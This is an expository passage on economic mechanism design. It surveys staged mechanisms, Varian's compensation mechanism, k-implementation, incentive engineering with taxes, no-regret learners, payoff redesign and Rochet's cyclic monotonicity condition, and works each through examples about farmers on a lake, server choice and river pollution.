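A designer who may only make payments can imitate the fines by giving each player a deposit in advance and taking it back if that player would owe a fine. In the example, each side's deposit is 9, and both sides keep their deposits if neither would owe a fine.

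### Slight doubts and angry buyers

Aghion and colleagues found that the buyer and seller must be sure of each other's knowledge to a degree that is almost impossible to reach. Suppose each sees only a signal of the good's quality. Both signals are nearly always right, but the buyer's is much more reliable. If the seller's signal is wrong about 1% of the time and the two qualities are equally likely, a seller who sees a high signal is about 99% sure the good is worth 14.

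Suppose that buyers always tell the truth and this one says "low". The seller concludes that he saw a low signal. Since his signal is more accurate than hers, she decides that hers was wrong. In Aghion and colleagues' model, she becomes about 99.5% sure that the good is worth 10, so she doesn't challenge him. But a buyer who saw a high signal can foresee this, so he says "low" too and gains about 4. Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues prove that no equilibrium comes close to truth-telling, even as the signals' errors shrink towards zero.

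With a slightly different pattern of errors, the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. Aghion and colleagues prove a general version of this result for finite games. If a staged mechanism reaches a goal that is not Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubt about the state creates a bad equilibrium. So the goals that staged mechanisms add to Maskin's are exactly the ones that depend on the players knowing the state perfectly.

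*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* replies that players typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only doubts consistent with this. The restriction is reasonable, but it doesn't restore truth-telling in the example, where the buyer already knows his own value for the good better than the seller does.

Even players who know everything may not act as the theory requires. A buyer who has lied about a good worth 14 loses only 1 by refusing the offer at 6, but his refusal takes the seller from 15 to −2. If the seller thinks that more than about three liars in ten would refuse out of spite, she does better to accept the 10. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found this kind of retaliation in the laboratory, even against justified challenges. The large fines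 provoked it, although in theory the size of the fines hardly matters as long as they are large enough. By including reciprocity in the theory, the three economists were able to explain the behaviour and design a new mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency.

### The compensation mechanism

In *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, Varian (1994) proposed a much simpler staged mechanism for people whose actions harm or benefit others. It needs no challenges, and its only fine can be very small.

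In the lake example, Ana drains $x$ tonnes of run-off, which saves her $12x - x^2$ and costs Ben $x^2/2$. Their combined payoff is highest at 4 tonnes. Both farmers know both formulas, but the designer knows neither. The mechanism has two stages.

1. Ana and Ben each announce a price per tonne at the same time. Call Ana's price $p_A$ and Ben's $p_B$.
2. Ana decides how much to drain. She pays Ben's price on every tonne, and Ben receives Ana's price on every tonne. Ana also pays a penalty of $(p_A - p_B)^2$ if the two prices differ.

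Neither farmer sets the price that he or she faces. Ana ends up with

$$12x - x^2 - p_B x - (p_A - p_B)^2,$$

and Ben with $p_A x - x^2/2$.

The prices are fixed by the second stage, so Ana drains until the last tonne saves her exactly Ben's price, which gives $x = (12 - p_B)/2$. In the first stage, her own price affects her only through the penalty, so she tries to match Ben's. Ben's price affects his payoff only through how much Ana drains. He wants her to drain until the last tonne costs him as much as he receives for it, which happens at $x = p_A$.

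Suppose both announce a price of 6. Ana drains 3 tonnes, and Ben receives 6 for the last tonne, which costs him only 3. He would like her to drain more, so he lowers his price, and Ana then wants to lower hers to match. If both announce 2, she drains 5 tonnes, and he receives 2 for the last tonne, which costs him 5, so he raises his price. Both farmers are content only when $p = (12 - p)/2$, so the price is 4 and Ana drains 4 tonnes. The price Ana pays then equals Ben's loss on the last tonne, so she drains the amount that gives the best total.

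Ana pays 16 and Ben receives 16, so the designer's budget balances and nobody pays a penalty. Ana ends with 16 and Ben with 8. Without the scheme, Ana would drain 6 tonnes and end with 36, while Ben would lose 18. Their total rises from 18 to 24, but Ana would not join voluntarily. Varian's mechanism leaves everyone at least as well off as if nobody had acted, which here means if Ana had drained nothing, so in effect it gives Ben the right to clean water.

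The farmers could also collude to cheat the designer. If Ana announces 6 and Ben announces 4, she still drains 4 tonnes and pays 16, but he collects 24. After the penalty of 4, they are together 4 better off, at the designer's expense. A penalty of 7 for each unit of difference between the prices would prevent this, because Ana never drains more than 6 tonnes at any price of zero or more, so each unit of difference brings the farmers at most 6.

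Like the seller's challenge, the mechanism relies on subgame perfection. Both farmers could announce 6, with Ana draining 3 tonnes and threatening to drain 3 at any price. Ben would then have no reason to change his announcement, and this is a Nash equilibrium, even though Ana's threat is not credible. Aghion and colleagues' theorem does not apply here because the mechanism's intended outcome is Maskin monotonic. At a price of 4, both farmers prefer 4 tonnes to any other amount. If their utilities change without lowering that outcome in either farmer's ranking, 4 remains the right price. The mechanism may still fail when the farmers have small doubts, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will, whereas it does imply this for the buyer's and seller's mechanism.

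The farmers may even reach the right price without knowing each other's formulas, if they play repeatedly and don't look ahead. Each round, Ana announces the price that Ben announced last time. Ben lowers his price if he received more for the last tonne than it cost him, and raises it if he received less. If both start at 6 and Ben changes his price by half the difference, his prices run 6, 4.5, 3.4, 3.3, 3.8, 4.2 and then settle at 4. If he reacts too strongly, the prices overshoot and may never settle.

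### Promises without a designer

In the original lake game, where each farmer either treats or doesn't, Ana and Ben can manage without a designer. Before choosing, each can make a binding promise to pay the other for treating. Each promises 3, the cost of treating, because the other's treatment brings them a benefit of 6. Both then treat, the payments cancel, and each ends with 3 instead of 0.

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested this arrangement in the laboratory with a prisoner's dilemma in which each subject could first offer to pay the other to cooperate. They found encouraging support for the mechanism, but also some evidence that subjects cared about cooperation and equity for their own sake. This complicates the test, because a subject with such tastes may cooperate for a smaller payment than the theory predicts, or reject an offer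 that seems unfair.

The idea resembles Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) say that Varian's mechanism complements Coase's approach, and note that the mechanism makes cooperation an equilibrium only in prisoner's dilemmas with certain payoffs.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that promises can fail even when everyone knows all the utilities and contracts cost nothing. In their model, a promise can depend on every player's actions, including those of the player who makes it. A small change to the lake game shows how this can happen. Suppose a farmer who treats alone also cleans his own shore, so he gets −1 instead of −3, and all other payoffs stay the same.

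Ana and Ben again promise each other 3 for treating. But Ana can now do better by replacing her promise with two others. She will pay Ben 1.1 if he treats and she does not, and 3 whenever she treats. The second promise cancels the reward Ben offers her, so she will certainly not treat. Ben can see this, and he gets 0.1 if he treats and 0 if he doesn't, so he treats. Ana ends with 4.9 instead of 3, and the total falls from 6 to 5.

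Ana and Ben can each secure 4.9 against any definite promise from the other, by promising to return whatever the other offers and adding the payment of 1.1. Their total is never more than 6, so they cannot both get 4.9, and no pair of definite promises is stable. The promises of 3 would still be an equilibrium if each could only promise to pay for the other's treatment, so the harm comes from promises that let a player commit to not treating.

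In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let one player, the leader, make such a commitment. She announces how she will play, possibly at random with stated probabilities, and how much utility she will transfer to the others for each outcome. The others see the announcement and then choose. We can lay out their example with the leader picking a column, the follower picking a row, and the leader's payoff listed first.

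| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Right is always better for the leader than Left, so without commitments she plays Right, the follower picks Middle, and she gets 0. To get him to pick Top instead, suppose she commits to playing Left with probability 1/3 and to paying him 1 if the outcome is Top and Right. All three rows then give him 2/3 on average. If he picks Top, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume he does when indifferent, she gets 1/3 on average. She needs both parts of the commitment. Without the payment, Top is never better for him than Bottom. If she never played Left, she would have to pay him at least as much to choose Top over Middle as she would gain from it.

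A leader who can commit chooses what is best for her own payoff, which may reduce the total. In the original lake game, Ana does best by committing not to treat and to pay Ben 3 if he treats. She then gets 3 and he gets 0, for a total of 3, which is half what they would have if both treated.

The leader can calculate such a plan because she knows the follower's utilities. If she fixes her own action, she can make him choose a particular response by paying him the difference between his best payoff and his payoff from that response. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that with one follower, a computer can find the best commitment quickly, whether or not the leader randomises. With several followers who move at once, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If the follower's utility is private and the leader knows only the probability of each of his possible types,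 the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult, even with one follower.

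## Paying players whose utilities are known, 2003 to 2026

The leader in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples is one of the players, so she can commit to an action as well as a payment. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a weaker designer, who stays outside the game and can only promise money. This designer knows every player's utility function and wants to spend as little as possible.

The model assumes only that players avoid dominated actions. An action is dominated if some other action does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The designer announces a payment $V_i(x) \ge 0$ for each player $i$ and each outcome $x$, which is added to that player's utility. The payments are a k-implementation if every outcome that can result from undominated actions in the new game is acceptable to the designer and costs it at most $k$ in total. The designer can promise arbitrarily large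 payments for any other outcome, because rational players never collect them.

### Promises that nobody collects

Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example with two users who each choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone on the fast server gets 6, and a user alone on the slow server gets 4. If both choose the same server, each gets half of what a lone user would get there.

| | User 2: fast | User 2: slow |
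|---|---|---|
| **User 1: fast** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **User 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The designer wants the users to choose different servers. Both ways of doing so are Nash equilibria, but the users have no way to know which one to expect, so they may choose the same server. The designer therefore promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and promises user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one.

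| | User 2: fast | User 2: slow |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1: fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **User 1: slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast server is now dominant for user 1, who gets 13 instead of 4 if user 2 chooses the fast server and 6 instead of 2 if user 2 chooses the slow one. The slow server is dominant for user 2, who gets 4 instead of 3 if user 1 chooses the fast server and 12 instead of 6 if user 1 chooses the slow one. They choose different servers, so the designer pays nothing. Eidenbenz, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) compare such promises to insurance in *Cost and Complexity of Harnessing Games with Payments*. User 1 can choose the fast server without worrying that user 2 might choose it too.

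Promises of 1 and 4 would have been enough, because user 1 can lose at most 1 by choosing the fast server and user 2 can lose at most 4 by choosing the slow one. The larger promises cost the designer no more if the users act separately, but they make collusion profitable. If both users choose the fast server, they collect a total of 16, of which 10 comes from the designer. On different servers they would get a total of 10, so user 1 could bribe user 2 to join him. With promises of 1 and 4, they get at most 8 by choosing the same server, so they can't gain by colluding. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave collusion to later work, but in this example a designer who knows the utilities can prevent it by keeping its promises small enough.

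The scheme always gives user 1 the better server. To make it fair, the designer can toss a coin in private to assign the servers, tell each user which one to choose, and promise 13 to a user who obeys when the other does not. A user sent to the slow server gets 4 by obeying instead of 3 if the other user obeys, and 15 instead of 6 if the other does not. Obeying is also better for a user sent to the fast server, so both obey, each gets 5 on average, and the designer again pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this works for every correlated equilibrium, which is a lottery over recommendations that each player wants to follow if the others do.

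### The price of a single outcome

For a target outcome $z$ in a finite game where every player has at least two actions, the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{a_i}\left[U_i(a_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z)\right].$$

The proof first shows that no scheme can cost less. If the payments leave $z_i$ as player $i$'s only undominated action, then $z_i$ must be dominant, because the game is finite. In particular, $z_i$ is at least as good as any other action $a_i$ when the others play their part in $z$:

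$$U_i(z) + V_i(z) \ge U_i(a_i, z_{-i}) + V_i(a_i, z_{-i}) \ge U_i(a_i, z_{-i}).$$

The second inequality holds because the designer cannot make a negative payment. The payment $V_i(z)$ must therefore cover the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating alone. Summing these amounts over the players gives the formula.

The designer can also achieve this cost by paying each player exactly that largest gain when everyone plays $z$. If any other player deviates from $z$, the designer promises player $i$ a larger sum for choosing $z_i$, enough to make $z_i$ strictly better than every alternative. It pays nothing to a player who chooses a different action. Each $z_i$ is then dominant, so the players choose $z$ and the designer owes only the payments at $z$.

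To set the payments at $z$, the designer must know exactly how much each player could gain by deviating alone. For the other promised payments, it needs only an upper limit on what a player could gain, since nobody should collect them.

A player who sticks to $z_i$ gains 0, so no maximum is negative. The total is zero only if every maximum is zero, meaning no player can gain by deviating alone. The outcomes that cost nothing are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

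In the server example, the other two outcomes have a positive price.

| Target | User 1's gain from deviating | User 2's gain from deviating | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different servers** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both fast** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Both slow** | 4 | 4 | 8 |

To keep the fast server free for maintenance, the designer would have to pay each user 4 for choosing the slow one. The users would collect these payments, unlike the promised 10.

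A designer can also bring about a bad equilibrium without paying the players anything. Eidenbenz and colleagues illustrate this with two bank robbers whom the police question separately. Each can stay silent, testify against the other, or confess to the robbery. The table shows how many years a prisoner serves for each choice.

| | Other silent | Other testifies | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|---|
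| **Silent** | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Testify** | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Confess** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Testifying is each man's dominant strategy, so both testify and serve 3 years. Their boss, Al Capone, can change this by promising each man money worth one year in prison if both stay silent, and money worth two years if only the other man testifies. Silence then becomes dominant, so both stay silent. Capone pays the equivalent of 2 years in total, but the men serve 4 fewer years between them, for a net gain of 2 years.

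The police chief can do better for his own side. If one prisoner confesses and the other stays silent, the chief offers to release the one who confessed and give him a share of the loot worth one year. If one confesses and the other testifies, the one who confessed would serve only 2 years. If both confess, each serves the full 4. Confessing is now dominant, so both confess and neither gets what was offered. The police give up nothing because joint confession was already an equilibrium. A prisoner whose partner confesses serves 4 years whatever he does.

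### Several acceptable outcomes

A designer often has no reason to insist on one outcome. Suppose that in the following game it only wants to keep the row player from choosing Bottom.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **Middle** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 11, 0 | 0, 0 |

The designer can promise the row player 1 for Top and Left, and a cent for Top and Right. Top then does as well as Bottom against Left and slightly better against Right, so Bottom is dominated. The designer pays at most 1. If it insisted on any one of the other four outcomes, it would have to pay 10 or 11, because in each of them one player could gain at least 10 by switching. Eidenbenz and colleagues give an example in which each single outcome costs 11 and the whole set costs 2, and note that the difference can be made arbitrarily large.

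Finding the cheapest scheme for a set is much harder, because the designer must choose which acceptable action will dominate each unwanted one and may also rule out some acceptable actions to save money. Monderer and Tennenholtz stated that this problem is NP-hard. They also proposed an easier version, exact implementation, in which the payments must rule out the unwanted actions but keep every acceptable one undominated. They gave an algorithm for this version that they believed always finds the lowest cost quickly.

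Eidenbenz and colleagues found errors in both results. The hardness proof translates a logic puzzle into a game and relies on the claim that a scheme costing 2 exists only if the puzzle has a solution, but such schemes also exist for puzzles without one. The algorithm raises a player's payment by the same amount in every acceptable outcome, even if the player needs the money in only one of them. When different players need payments in different outcomes, these extra amounts can add up. In a counterexample by Eidenbenz and colleagues, the algorithm computes a cost of 5 when 3 is enough.

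They offered a slower algorithm that tries every way of matching unwanted actions with acceptable ones that could dominate them. They also conjectured that no fast method exists, but could prove this only for a designer who minimises the average payment over the remaining outcomes instead of the largest one. Their proof uses games in which paying 1 for an acceptable action makes it dominate a certain group of unwanted actions. To keep the average low, the designer must find the fewest acceptable actions whose groups together include all the unwanted ones. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. The argument fails when only the largest payment counts, because paying 1 for every acceptable action then costs no more than paying it for one.

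*Complexity and Algorithms of K-implementation* (Deng, Tang and Zheng, 2016) announced a proof that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. *Game Implementation* (2022) questions the part of the proof about checking and reports a flaw in the slower algorithm of Eidenbenz and colleagues. It also proves that the general problem is NP-hard with only two players, even if the designer has no money to spend, and that exact implementation is also NP-hard. Monderer and Tennenholtz were therefore right that the general problem is hard, although their proof was wrong. Their claim about the exact version could be true only if every problem in NP could be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt.

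A designer who knows every player's utilities can calculate the cost of a single outcome with a few subtractions, but even with that information may be unable to find the cheapest scheme for a large set of outcomes in a reasonable time.

### Goals that no tax can outweigh

In k-implementation, a large enough payment can make a player choose anything. In *Incentive engineering for Boolean games*, Wooldridge, Endriss and colleagues (2013) thought this unrealistic. For example, a person whose goal is to stay alive will pursue it no matter how high the tax is.

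In a Boolean game, each player controls some yes-or-no choices and has a goal, written as a logical formula about everyone's choices. Players care most about achieving their goals and consider costs only when choosing among actions that serve those goals equally well. The designer has its own objective, also written as a formula, and can tax any choice.

Their first example can be restated as a story about the lake. Ben needs safe drinking water, which he can get by cleaning the lake or digging a well. Ana needs a clean lake, but only Ben can clean it. Cleaning costs him 10 and the well costs nothing, so he digs the well. If the designer taxes the well at 11, Ben cleans the lake instead and pays no tax, and both farmers achieve their goals. No tax could make him do neither, because he would then have no safe water.

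To choose this tax, the designer must know that cleaning costs Ben 10 and that either source of water would satisfy him. If he wants the well for its own sake, he digs it and pays the 11, Ana still has a dirty lake, and a higher tax would not stop him.

Wooldridge and colleagues point out that the VCG mechanism is also a system of taxes, but one that aims to make people reveal private preferences. The designer in their model already knows the preferences and uses taxes only to change behaviour. They regard the two approaches as complementary. They also distinguish between weak implementation, in which at least one Nash equilibrium meets the designer's objective, and strong implementation, in which at least one equilibrium exists and all of them meet the objective.

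### Taxes over time

Later researchers extended this approach to games with many rounds, under names such as incentive engineering and equilibrium design. In *Incentive Design for Rational Agents*, Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues (2024) describe players' goals in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the water is always clean". Each goal has a score between −1 and 1 instead of being true or false. The score for "the water is always clean" is the score for "the water is clean" at the worst moment.

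Their main example has two firms on a river and a village downstream. In each period, a firm earns 0.4 if it discharges its waste water untreated and 0.2 if it cleans the water first. If both discharge untreated water, pollution rises by one unit. If only one does, the river carries the waste away and pollution stays the same. If both clean their water, pollution falls by one unit unless the river is already clean. Once pollution reaches a certain level, the river is ruined for good. The village can use the river or a more expensive source. Without taxes, there is an equilibrium in which both firms always discharge untreated water and ruin the river.

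A regulator wants the river, which starts clean, to stay perfectly clean. It can tax each firm, but only in fixed steps of 0.2. A static scheme sets the taxes according to the current state of the game, here the pollution level and what everyone has just done. A tax of 0.6 on each discharge leaves the firm with −0.2, so it prefers to clean. The regulator could tax both firms this way, which makes both clean although the river could absorb the waste of one, or tax only one firm, which would be unfair.

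A dynamic scheme can depend on the whole history, so it can tax the two firms in alternate periods. The untaxed firm discharges into the river and the other cleans. The river stays clean, and each firm earns an average of 0.3 per period instead of 0.2. Hyland and colleagues call this fair and efficient. However, each firm's goal in the example is to always have a high profit after tax, so only its worst period counts. Taking turns therefore benefits the firms only if they care about average profits, as real firms presumably do.

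Hyland and colleagues study two tasks, verification and synthesis. In verification, the regulator proposes a scheme, and a computer checks whether the objective reaches a required score in at least one equilibrium, or in all of them. In synthesis, the computer must find such a scheme or show that none exists. Their method treats the regulator as an extra player who announces taxes before the others move in each period. The computer then evaluates a formula, for example one that is true if the regulator has a strategy for which every equilibrium among the other players meets the objective.

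The results are the same for dominant-strategy equilibria, Nash equilibria, and equilibria that also withstand deviations by groups up to a given size.

| Task | Static taxes | Dynamic taxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Check a scheme** | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| **Find a scheme that works in some equilibrium** | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| **Find a scheme that works in every equilibrium** | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard, solvable in 3EXPTIME |

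In 2EXPTIME, the number of steps can grow roughly like $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is the size of the problem, so increasing $n$ by 1 squares the running time. 3EXPTIME adds one more level of exponents. These are worst cases. The time to check a scheme is doubly exponential only in the length of the goals, which Hyland and colleagues expect to be short in most applications. Finding a scheme also takes time exponential in the precision of the taxes, so using coarser tax steps makes the search faster.

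If the computer finds that a scheme works in every equilibrium, the regulator has proof of this before anyone plays. But a scheme that leaves the game without any equilibrium also passes the check, because there is no equilibrium in which it fails. Strong implementation, as Wooldridge and colleagues define it, excludes such schemes.

The check also requires the players' goals as input. To decide whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, the computer has to compare each player's score with the score after every possible deviation, and it needs the formula for that player's goal to calculate those scores.

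### Players who learn

All of these schemes rely on players who can work out their best actions. In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu instead consider no-regret learners, who learn by repetition and whose average shortfall against their best fixed action in hindsight tends to zero. The designer can change the payoffs in every round, at a cost that depends on how far the new payoffs are from the original ones.

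For example, suppose the designer charges 4 to any farmer in the original lake game who does not treat. If Ben treats, Ana now gets 3 by treating and 2 by not treating. If he does not, she gets −3 by treating and −4 by not treating. Treating is therefore better by exactly 1 in every round, so if Ana fails to treat in 100 rounds, she falls 100 short of what she would get by always treating. But a no-regret learner's total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grows like the square root of that number, for instance, Ana fails to treat in at most about 100 of the first 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 of the first million.

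The designer leaves the payoffs unchanged when both farmers treat, so its cost per round also falls towards zero. With subsidies alone, the same target would cost 6 in every round. As in the server example, the designer saves money by changing the payoffs only for outcomes that the players learn to avoid. Ma, Wu and Zhu prove more generally that the share of rounds in which the players miss the target falls towards zero, and that the designer's total cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

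However, the tax has to exceed the gain from not treating. If this gain were 5 instead of 3, a tax of 4 would leave the farmers better off not treating. They would learn not to treat as reliably as they learn to treat when the gain is 3, and the designer would incur a cost in almost every round.

### Payoffs from a fixed list

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Game Changer Problem*, continue this line of work with a designer who replaces the payoffs once and for all. The new payoffs must come from a fixed list $\Omega$, such as the grades from A to F or whole numbers of gold coins. If $R^o$ is the old table of payoffs and $R$ the new one, the designer solves

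$$\max_{z}\max_{R}\; W(z) - \lVert R - R^o \rVert_1,$$

where the target $z$ must be the only equilibrium of the new game and every entry of $R$ must be in $\Omega$. Here $W(z)$ is the value of the target to the designer, and the second term adds up the sizes of all the changes to the table.

This measure and k-implementation give very different costs, because this one includes changes to outcomes that never occur. In the server example, the two promises of 10 would cost 20. In the lake game with whole-number payoffs, treating is worse by 3 in each of two cases for each farmer, and it must become better by at least 1. Four payoffs must therefore change by 4 each, for a total cost of 16, compared with 6 under k-implementation. The measure of Han and colleagues suits a designer who has to justify every change to the rules, or an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

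The designer needs only a few distinct payoff values. In a game with any number of players, two values are enough to make a target action strictly dominant for each player, because the designer can assign the higher value to that action and the lower value to every other. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the designer needs three values. The first player's payoff at the target must be higher than what that player would get by deviating, and lower than what that player would get if the second player deviated.

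The fixed list also makes an exact solution possible. If payoffs can be any real number, there is no cheapest table in which the target action is strictly better, because the margin can always be made smaller. Earlier methods therefore required a small margin and found only approximate solutions. With a fixed list, the smallest possible margin is the gap between neighbouring values.

For zero-sum games, the algorithm tries each value in the list as the payoff at the target. It then moves every other payoff as little as possible, first to the nearest value in the list and then, if necessary, to the nearest one on the correct side of the target's payoff. In one example, the first player's payoffs are 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row, and the list contains the whole numbers from −1 to 2. To make the top-left outcome the only equilibrium, the designer can raise its payoff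 to 1 or lower the one below it to −1. Either change costs 1. The new equilibrium is also the only correlated equilibrium, so the designer doesn't need to know which of the two concepts describes the players.

Han and colleagues state that their problem does not involve players with private types. A designer who can replace the players' whole payoffs needs the old ones only to measure the size of the change. A tournament organiser may come close to this if competitors care only about points. The assumption is less convincing in another of the paper's examples, a company with a new chief executive, where the payoffs are hourly wages in whole numbers. Employees also care about effort, and the executive cannot change that part of their payoffs. Their response to a new wage therefore still depends on utilities that the executive may not know.

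### Small errors in known utilities

When the players' utilities are public, a designer can make threats and promises that cost nothing, pay the lowest possible price, and prove in advance that a scheme will work. A small mistake about the utilities can eliminate all three advantages.

The cheapest scheme for the original lake game pays each farmer 3 if both treat. The designer may also promise 100 to a farmer who treats alone, since nobody should collect it. Suppose that treating costs Ben 3.1 instead of 3. If both treat, he gets 2.9 plus the payment of 3, or 5.9, but if only Ana treats, he gets 6. Treating is still dominant for Ana, so she treats alone, and the designer has to pay her 100 because of an error of 0.1 in Ben's cost.

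A more cautious designer would pay each farmer 3.5 if both treat, and promise 5 to one who treats alone. This scheme works for any cost up to 3.5 and is only 1 more expensive in total. If one farmer's cost is above 3.5, the designer loses at most the 5 promised to the other. The lowest price leaves no room for error at the target outcome, and adding room there costs money. Larger promises at other outcomes cost nothing if the scheme works, but they increase the loss if it fails.

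Even a correct proof holds only for the utilities it assumes. In the river example, a computer can confirm that a tax of 0.6 on each discharge keeps the water clean when cleaning leaves a firm with 0.2. If cleaning is more expensive than the regulator believes and leaves each firm with −0.3, both firms prefer to discharge, which leaves each with −0.2 after tax. They then discharge and pay the tax in every period until the river is ruined.

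## One payment rule for every utility the players might have, 2003 to 2022

On the lake, paying 3.5 instead of 3 protected the designer against small mistakes about the farmers' costs. This worked because the designer wanted the same action from every farmer. A designer who wants different types to act differently, but sees only their actions, must offer all types the same payments, and sometimes no such payments will produce the desired actions, whatever the budget.

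### A target that no budget can reach

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove this with a player who may be of type $s$ or type $t$ and who chooses Up or Down. The designer wants to make Up dominant for type $s$ and Down dominant for type $t$. The table shows the player's payoffs if the other player chooses Left.

| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Type $s$** | 0 | 7 |
| **Type $t$** | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the designer pays $x$ for Up and $y$ for Down in this case. Type $s$ chooses Up only if $0 + x \ge 7 + y$, so $x$ must exceed $y$ by at least 7. Type $t$ chooses Down only if $5 + x \le 4 + y$, so $y$ must exceed $x$ by at least 1. No pair of payments meets both requirements. Taxes don't help, because only the difference between $x$ and $y$ matters.

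The target is already a Nash equilibrium whatever the players' types, and here the other player chooses Right in that equilibrium. A designer who could see the types could therefore make the target dominant without paying anything, by promising a large sum to type $s$ alone for Up and to type $t$ alone for Down, payable only if the other player chose Left.

The general reason is short. Hold the other players' actions fixed, and let $u_s(a)$ be type $s$'s utility from action $a$ and $v(a)$ the payment for it. If type $s$ should choose $a$ and type $t$ should choose $b$, the payments must satisfy

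$$u_s(a) + v(a) \ge u_s(b) + v(b) \quad\text{and}\quad u_t(b) + v(b) \ge u_t(a) + v(a).$$

Rearranging gives

$$u_s(a) - u_s(b) \;\ge\; v(b) - v(a) \;\ge\; u_t(a) - u_t(b).$$

Suitable payments for this pair exist exactly when the left side is at least as large as the right. In the example, the left side is −7 and the right side is 1, so no suitable payments exist. A payment makes an action more attractive to both types by the same amount, so it cannot change which type likes the action more.

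Suppose treatment costs some farmers on the lake 2 and others 4, and the designer wants only the first group to treat. Treating changes their utilities by −2 and −4, so the condition holds and any payment between 2 and 4 works. Now suppose the farmers with the higher cost have sandy soil, and their run-off does 9 of harm while the other farmers' run-off does only 1. The designer should now want only the farmers with sandy soil to treat, but the condition fails because −4 is less than −2. Any payment that persuades them also persuades the others, who then spend 2 to prevent harm of 1. The designer would have to test the soil and pay only the farmers whose soil is sandy.

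### When every pair passes and the whole fails

With three or more actions, checking pairs of types may not be enough. Suppose the designer wants type 1 to cut reeds in the lake, type 2 to dredge it and type 3 to patrol it.

| | Cut reeds | Dredge | Patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Type 2** | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Type 3** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Any two types pass the test. For types 1 and 2, for example, the designer can pay 1.5 more for cutting reeds than for dredging. But no payments work for all three types, because each type prefers the next type's job to its own by 1. Cutting reeds would have to pay at least 1 more than dredging, dredging at least 1 more than patrolling, and patrolling at least 1 more than cutting reeds.

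Rochet found the general condition in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). Let $f(t)$ be the action that the designer wants from type $t$. Payments exist if and only if every cycle of types $t_0, t_1, \dots, t_m = t_0$ satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\left[u_{t_k}(f(t_k)) - u_{t_k}(f(t_{k+1}))\right] \ge 0.$$

This condition, called cyclic monotonicity, means that the types could not raise their total utility by exchanging actions. With two types, it reduces to the condition for a pair. The target in the table fails it because the three types get a total of 6, but would get 9 if each took the next type's job. If the payments depend on the other players' actions, as they may in payoff redesign, the condition must hold separately for each combination of those actions.

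The condition is necessary because the payments cancel when the types' requirements are added up around a cycle. To see why it is also sufficient, let $d(s,t) = u_s(f(t)) - u_s(f(s))$. The payment for $f(s)$ must exceed the payment for $f(t)$ by at least this amount. The designer adds up these amounts along every chain of types that starts at $s$, and pays the largest total for $f(s)$, or nothing if no total is positive. Cyclic monotonicity ensures that a chain cannot raise its total by returning to a type it has already visited. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) describes a similar procedure for calculating information rents.

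Suppose type 3's utility from patrolling rises from 2 to 6. The chain from type 1 through type 2 to type 3 adds up to 2, so cutting reeds pays 2. Dredging pays 1 and patrolling pays nothing. With these payments, each type likes its own job at least as much as the other two. If the designer wants nobody to take certain other actions, it can raise all three payments equally until those actions attract no one.

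Checking every cycle is tedious, and in some settings checking pairs of types is enough. *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?* (Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy, 2021) cites a theorem by Saks and Yu that pairs are enough when there are finitely many outcomes and the set of possible utility functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two possible functions is also possible. The three types in the table do not form a convex set. If all their weighted averages were possible too, any rule that gave the three types these jobs would fail the check for some pair of types. The paper extends the theorem to some sets that are not convex, such as the utilities of buyers who regard goods as substitutes.

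### The same action from every type

If the designer wants the same action from all types, every term in Rochet's sum is zero and the condition always holds. But the designer needs to see the action, and in contract theory an employer usually sees only results, which depend partly on luck. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) gives an example with two types in which no payments make both choose a particular action.

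When the designer does see actions, the calculation for known utilities needs only one change. The payment at the target $z$ must cover the largest gain from deviating that any possible type of the player could have. If $U_i(x; t_i)$ is player $i$'s utility when its type is $t_i$, the worst-case price is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{t_i}\max_{a_i}\left[U_i(a_i, z_{-i}; t_i) - U_i(z; t_i)\right].$$

For two farmers with gains between 1 and 5, this is 5 each, or 10 in total, even if only one farmer in a thousand has a gain of 5.

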